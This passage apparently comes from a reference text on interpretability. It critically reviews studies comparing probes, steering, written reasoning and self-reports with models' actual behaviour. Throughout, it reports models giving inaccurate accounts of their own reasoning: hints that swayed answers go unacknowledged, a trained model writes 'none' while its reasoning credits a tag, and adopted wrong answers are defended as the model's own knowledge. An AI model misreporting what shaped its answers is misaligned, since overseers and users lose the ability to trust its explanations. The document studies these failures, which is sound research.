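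This experiment shows that training examples can set the direction of a judgment, but it doesn't explain why the developers' own post-training reduced d′. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce that fall. A search of the training data for OLMo 2 and Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge authorship. This fits the idea that post-training improves the kinds of judgment it includes examples of, but two sets of training data are too few to establish it.

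### A clinical test with two sources of cases

A large gap between a probe's results and a model's answers can also come from how the researchers chose the cases and scored the responses. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to assess 400 patient messages and notes for hazards that required action, such as an overdose. The model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), while a probe on its internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

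That subtraction compares two different measures. An AUC reflects harmless cases as well as hazards, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. On accuracy, the probe scored 96% and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points. Part of this gap came from the scoring, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" in the model's responses and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Better scoring rules raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%.

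The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients, of which only 12 were hazards. A probe that recognised nothing but the source would therefore do quite well. If we pick a hazard and a harmless case at random, the chance that the hazard is a written case is 132/144, or 0.917, and the chance that the harmless case is a real message is 188/256, or 0.734. Counting pairs from the same source as ties, we get

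AUC = 0.917 × 0.734 + ½ (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.83.

Always guessing "hazard" for written cases and "harmless" for real messages would be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the model.

The obvious check is to score the probe separately for each source. Basu and colleagues report the model's own detection rates by source, but not the probe's AUC. The probe's overall AUC does set a lower limit on its AUC for each source. An overall AUC of 0.982 means that the probe put about 1.8% of all hazard–harmless pairs in the wrong order, and about 24% of all pairs consist of two written cases. Even if every mistake were among those, the AUC for the written cases would be about 0.92. The same calculation for the real messages gives a limit of only about 0.70, because they contain so few hazards. The source therefore can't explain the probe's success on the written cases, but the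 overall AUC is much weaker evidence about the real messages.

Words such as "overdose" might explain much of the probe's high score. The probe used an average over all the words in the prompt, and its AUC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer. Without a text-only baseline, the score is evidence that the hazard was easy to read from the model's states, but not that the model had inferred the danger.

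### What successful and failed corrections show

If a probe can read the right answer, a tester might try to correct the model by steering it towards what the probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with the prompts that assigned words to items. They added a vector to the model's state, half as long as the state, that pointed from the model's wrong word towards a target word. The *oracle* target was the right word, and the probe target was whichever word the probe read from the state. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length.

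| Model | Training step | Errors | Repaired: oracle target | Repaired: probe target | Repaired: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

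Steering can spoil right answers as well as repair errors, so the test needs to count both. At step 8,000, steering the smaller model towards the probe's target lowered its accuracy across all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%. By the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

In the oracle repairs, the tester supplied the right word, so they don't show that the model had it. Repairs with the probe's target are more informative because the probe had to find the word in the state. But, as with any steering, they don't show that the unedited model uses this direction. These repairs increased during training, which could be because the probe chose the right target more often or because the model became easier to steer. Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't record which targets were right, so the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

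Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the best reported result for each method, judged by its effect on detected and missed hazards. It also includes a second result for the concept method because that result has a matching random control.

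| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 20 hazard-related concepts to a high level seen in detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | Not reported |
| Setting 20 hazard-related concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Raising 20 sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
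| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run at this strength |

The best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Even that result may be too favourable, because Basu and colleagues calculated the steering direction from the same hazards they were trying to correct. The counts also leave out harmless cases, so an edit that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would appear to correct every missed hazard and lose none of the detected ones.

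Basu and colleagues suggest that the failures reveal fundamental limits on this kind of steering, but the model may still use the information. The steering direction was the difference between hazards the model had detected and those it had missed, which overlapped only partly with the direction that separated hazards from harmless cases (cosine 0.50, where 1 would be the same direction). Each edit to Qwen also changed only one layer, so later layers could still draw on unedited information from other positions. An edit might also have made a warning more likely without producing one of the phrases that counted as a detection.

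The sparse autoencoder result is the least informative. Editing the hazard features changed no detections, and neither did editing random features, so the edit may have been too weak to affect the model's decisions at all. The autoencoder was also far from sparse, averaging 1,455 active features per token. A useful positive control would be an edit at the same layer that is known to change the response, such as replacing the whole state with one from a different case.

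Changing the message itself would more directly test whether the model uses the information. If a patient reports taking 20 tablets, the tester can change the number to 2 and leave the rest unchanged. If the model's recommendation changes, the model uses the dose, even if no steering direction has corrected its errors.

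## Checking reasoning text and self-reports against measured influence

Suppose a user tells the model that the seal is probably to blame. The model answers "seal" and adds that it relied only on the inspection report. A self-report is a separate output from the answer, so the tester checks it by asking the same question again without the user's suggestion. If the model now answers "filter", the suggestion changed the answer and the self-report was false.

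| | The model says it relied on the suggestion | The model does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer depends on the suggestion** | Accurate | Omission: use without mention |
| **The answer does not depend on it** | False attribution: mention without use | Accurate |

A model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so one run without the information isn't enough to show whether it influenced the answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, sample one answer with the information and four *counterfactual answers* without it. They call the information influential if the first answer matches it and at most one of the four counterfactual answers does. They call it non-influential if the first answer doesn't match it, or if at least three of the four counterfactual answers match it. When exactly two match, they drop the case.

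Suppose a model always answers "seal" when given the suggestion and one time in five without it. A single counterfactual run would label the suggestion non-influential 20% of the time. Four runs would give that label only 2.7% of the time, and another 15% of cases would be excluded.

This label is narrower than "used" is elsewhere in this reference. A suggestion counts as non-influential if it raises the margin for an answer the model would give anyway, or if it is wrong and prompts the model to correct the user. When the report and the suggestion are each enough to produce "seal" (overdetermination), neither counts as influential.

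### Experiments with hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out cues that influenced its answer. In later experiments, researchers added a hint to the prompt that pointed to a particular answer, selected the responses that the hint influenced, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, acknowledged the hint in 39% of these responses.

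Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for the same model. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the influenced responses contained no acknowledgment of the hint.

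A model could score 100% on this measure by mentioning every hint, including those that didn't affect its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for such false positives and still found that reasoning models are significantly better at mentioning cues than other models. But Young found in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that models acknowledge misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who sees only the final answer may not benefit.

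Zhou and colleagues tested final answers from eleven proprietary models in October 2026. They asked 1,708 questions, each with a correct and a wrong suggestion from the user, and told the models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential suggestions that it doesn't credit. A model would score 0.50 by always crediting the suggestion, never crediting it, or guessing.

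| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

An experiment that counted only omissions would have ranked GPT-5 mini first, although it also credits most of the suggestions that made no difference.

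These omissions were rare in absolute terms, because the suggestions seldom swayed the models. For the eight models in the first round of tests, a wrong suggestion influenced the answers to at most 5.9% of trivia questions and 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. The providers didn't show the models' reasoning, so it's unknown whether the reasoning mentioned the suggestions.

### Training a model to report influence

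Counterfactual answers can also supply the labels for training. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, has four steps.

1. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer. It ends each response with a line that says what it relied on.
2. Four answers without the information determine whether it was influential.
3. Software rewrites only the last line. If the information was influential, the line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line says "none".
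4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 105 new trivia questions with user suggestions.

| Method | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Instruction to name only information that changed the answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Training to acknowledge suggestions in the reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
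| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The 95% interval for CREDIT's score runs from 0.80 to 0.91, and two more training runs scored 0.87 and 0.90. Training on shuffled labels gave the model the same practice in writing the last line, so the gain must come from the correct labels. Three other models improved from 0.60 to 0.87, from 0.62 to 0.85 and from 0.80 to 0.90, though Zhou and colleagues call the last gain borderline given how small the test is.

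Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning did work there, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the acknowledgments didn't carry over to the final answer. CREDIT can produce a similar mismatch. In one case, a tag in the prompt falsely named Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramon Mercader assassinated. The trained model gave that answer and credited the tag in its reasoning, but wrote "none" on its last line. Without the tag, it answered "Leon Trotsky" all four times. Among responses with a draft in the reasoning, the last line contradicted the draft in 26% after training, up from 2% before.

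### Access to the cause, or a rule for mentioning it

A model could do well on this test without access to what caused its answer. The simplest shortcut is to attribute the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89 across the three main models and three question sets, because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. CREDIT's 0.86 falls within that range, so the score alone doesn't show that a model has such access.

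When the answer and the suggestion agree, the rule always credits the suggestion and scores 0.50. CREDIT scored 0.77 on these cases (interval 0.69 to 0.84), up from 0.49 before training, so it had learned more than to check for agreement. The trained model still wrongly credited some suggestions. For example, it said it wouldn't have known that Monopoly has 32 houses if the user hadn't suggested it, although it gave the same number in all four runs without the suggestion.

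The model could also estimate whether it would have known the answer. Among answers that agreed with the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87. But when the classifier was also told whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91 without the statement, and the statement added only 0.03 (interval 0.004 to 0.07). Much of the information in the statements could therefore come from judging whether the suggestion is right. Asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer worked less well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on a larger set of 500 questions, compared with 0.80 for CREDIT.

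The kind of information mattered a lot, which suggests that training did not give the model general access to the causes of its answers. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to attribute its answers either to the user or to nothing. The full training raised the score by 0.24 for answers in question metadata and by 0.11 for users who claimed expertise, neither of which appeared in training. With different wording, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08.

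The method failed for answers in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The gain there was 0.01 (interval −0.06 to 0.08). When a system-prompt note gave a wrong answer, the trained model was right 1% of the time, yet it credited influential system-prompt notes in only 2% of cases. These results suggest that CREDIT mainly teaches a model when to mention particular kinds of sources.

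Zhou and colleagues claim that models report influence accurately, but not that they introspect. They say that evidence of introspection would require influence that nobody could predict from the information itself. Researchers could create such influence by training a model to follow suggestions on an arbitrary half of topics and ignore them on the other half, without ever stating the rule. They could then take only the answers that agreed with the suggestion and check whether the model says the suggestion influenced it on the first half of topics but not on the second. If it does, guessing from the question's difficulty could not explain its statements.

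### How reasoning can matter and still omit its cause

Each word a model writes becomes input for the words that follow, so written reasoning can affect the answer. But the prompt also affects what the model writes. A user's suggestion might lead the model to write that seals in this kind of pump wear out quickly, when it would otherwise have discussed filters. That reasoning then makes "seal" a more likely answer, even though it never mentions the user.

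A tester who can supply the reasoning text can measure the two routes separately. The table gives invented margins for "seal" over "filter".

| | Reasoning written with the suggestion | Reasoning written without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion in the prompt** | +4.0 | −1.5 |
| **No suggestion in the prompt** | +3.5 | −2.0 |

The suggestion raises the margin by 6.0, from −2.0 to +4.0. Changing only the reasoning raises it by 5.5, while changing only the prompt raises it by 0.5. Nearly all of the suggestion's influence therefore passes through the reasoning, which may not mention the suggestion. If editing the reasoning changes the answer, that is evidence that the model uses its reasoning, but not that the reasoning mentions everything that shaped it.

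Some of the omissions in Zhou and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. In 32 of the 50 omissions they examined, the trained model adopted an answer and presented it as its own knowledge. When that answer was wrong, the model typically argued for it in its reasoning. For instance, it defended the claim that an antitussive (a cough medicine) treats allergies by saying that allergies can cause a dry cough.

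### Editing an agent's reasoning

An agent is a model that chooses actions in an environment, so a tester can compare its reasoning with its actions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a text maze based on Arghal and colleagues' maze. The model had to collect a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of the four moves, which gave a probability for each move at each point.

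The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference settled before the announcement, usually by hundreds of tokens. The text after the preference settles can therefore read as deliberation even though the model would make the same move if interrupted.

The reasoning text still strongly influenced the model's choice of move. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from a second decision, which had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the second decision's move a probability of 60–67% and the first decision's move 13–17%, whether they transplanted 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

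A single sentence could have the same effect. When the researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70%. When that probability was at least 95%, the model switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

The researchers also edited the model's internal states at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, where a readout could predict how decisively the model favoured one move. The readout's rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the reasoning's length.

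| Edit to the internal states | Runs that produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of equal size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the states with that part from another decision | 0% |
| Replace the states completely, at the best layer | 20.8% |

This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The readout detected how settled the choice was, not which move the model preferred, so there was little reason to expect editing those states to select a particular move. The edits also left the earlier reasoning readable, while the added sentence explicitly named the new move. Okcu and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the model ignores the edited information. A fairer test would repeat the edits where a probe can identify the move.

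### Comparing beliefs with actions

In these studies, a *belief* is an estimate of the situation that a tester decodes from a model's internal states or gets by asking the model. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best action under that belief minus the expected value of the action the model chose.

Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is on square 1 and a 20% chance that it is on square 2. Moving right is worth 1 on square 1 and 0 on square 2, while moving up is worth 0 on square 1 and 1 on square 2. Under this belief, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has an expected value of 0.2. If the agent moves up, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

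In the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. But the decoded belief became less precise. A probe's accuracy at identifying the agent's exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, so a more precise belief about the maze can't explain the smaller gap.

The values are a weak point in this calculation because Okcu and colleagues had to infer them from the agent's own moves. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Better estimates of the agent's values, rather than better use of its beliefs, could therefore explain part of the fall in the gap.

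Games with stated payoffs avoid this problem. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models repeatedly choose A or B against an opponent with a fixed strategy. A linear probe estimated from the model's internal states how often the opponent would choose A. The researchers then calculated the best response to this estimate. If p is the estimated chance that the opponent chooses A, an action's expected payoff is

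p × (payoff against A) + (1 − p) × (payoff against B).

Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. The best response to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, and would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

Some of this gap has nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In one example game, action A gives 4.2 or 4.4 and action B gives 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Because the researchers drew the payoffs independently from the same range, one action is better regardless of the opponent's move in about half of such games. The model's belief doesn't affect which action is better in these games, so a model that plays the worse one has failed to compare the payoffs. The best response to a fixed guess of p = 0.5 would be a useful baseline for measuring how much the decoded belief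 contributes.

The models also had a bias towards the letter A. They often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". Swapping the labels showed that the bias followed the letter rather than the order of the options.

Steering the models towards a different belief about the opponent had only a modest effect, moving their choices closer to the expected ones in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. One objection is that the probe may have found only part of a richer representation that controls the action. In that case, the weak effect would reflect a poor probe rather than the models' failure to act on their beliefs.

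Sobotka and colleagues reply that the accurate estimate was still available where the model chose its action, in a form that the next layer could easily read. The gap could arise because the representation that controlled the action didn't use that estimate. They add that the payoff comparison involves no steering, and that best responses to the beliefs the models stated when asked also earned more than the models' own play.

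This reply supports the claim that the models had information that would have allowed better play, but it doesn't show that they formed a belief and then failed to act on it. The opponent's strategy is close to a simple count of past moves, and a classifier trained directly on the game history estimated it almost as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore have read traces of those moves and computed part of the count itself. A model that never combines the moves into an estimate needs a different correction from one that makes the estimate but doesn't use it.

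### Stated judgments and tool use

A tester without access to internal states can compare what a model says it should do with what it does. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks that required external tools, only the model's own abilities, or both. In one prompt, the model listed the tools that a task required without carrying it out. In another, it did the task and could call tools freely. The *directional gap* is

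(share of tasks with the right list but the wrong tool use) − (share with the wrong list but the right tool use).

| Model and tasks | Right list, wrong use | Wrong list, right use | Both wrong | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mixed tasks | 73.6% | 1.1% | 17.4% | +72.6 |
| GPT-4o, mixed tasks | 4.9% | 4.9% | 89.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, no tools needed | 42.0% | 8.3% | 47.0% | +33.7 |
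| Qwen3-235B without reasoning, no tools needed | 1.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% | −37.2 |

A positive gap means that the model's lists were right more often than its tool use. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said correctly that a task needed no tools and then called one anyway. Qwen3-235B more often listed tools that it then didn't call. A gap of zero doesn't mean that a model is consistent or competent, since GPT-4o got both its list and its tool use wrong in most of the mixed tasks.

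The large gaps on mixed tasks partly reflect strict scoring. GPT-4o's lists overlapped with the correct ones by 54% on average, but only 5.7% of its lists were scored as correct. The lists also came from a separate prompt, so they don't show what judgment, if any, the model made when it called the tool. Researchers could test whether the stated judgment affects which tools the model calls by asking for the list immediately before the task and then replacing it with a different one.
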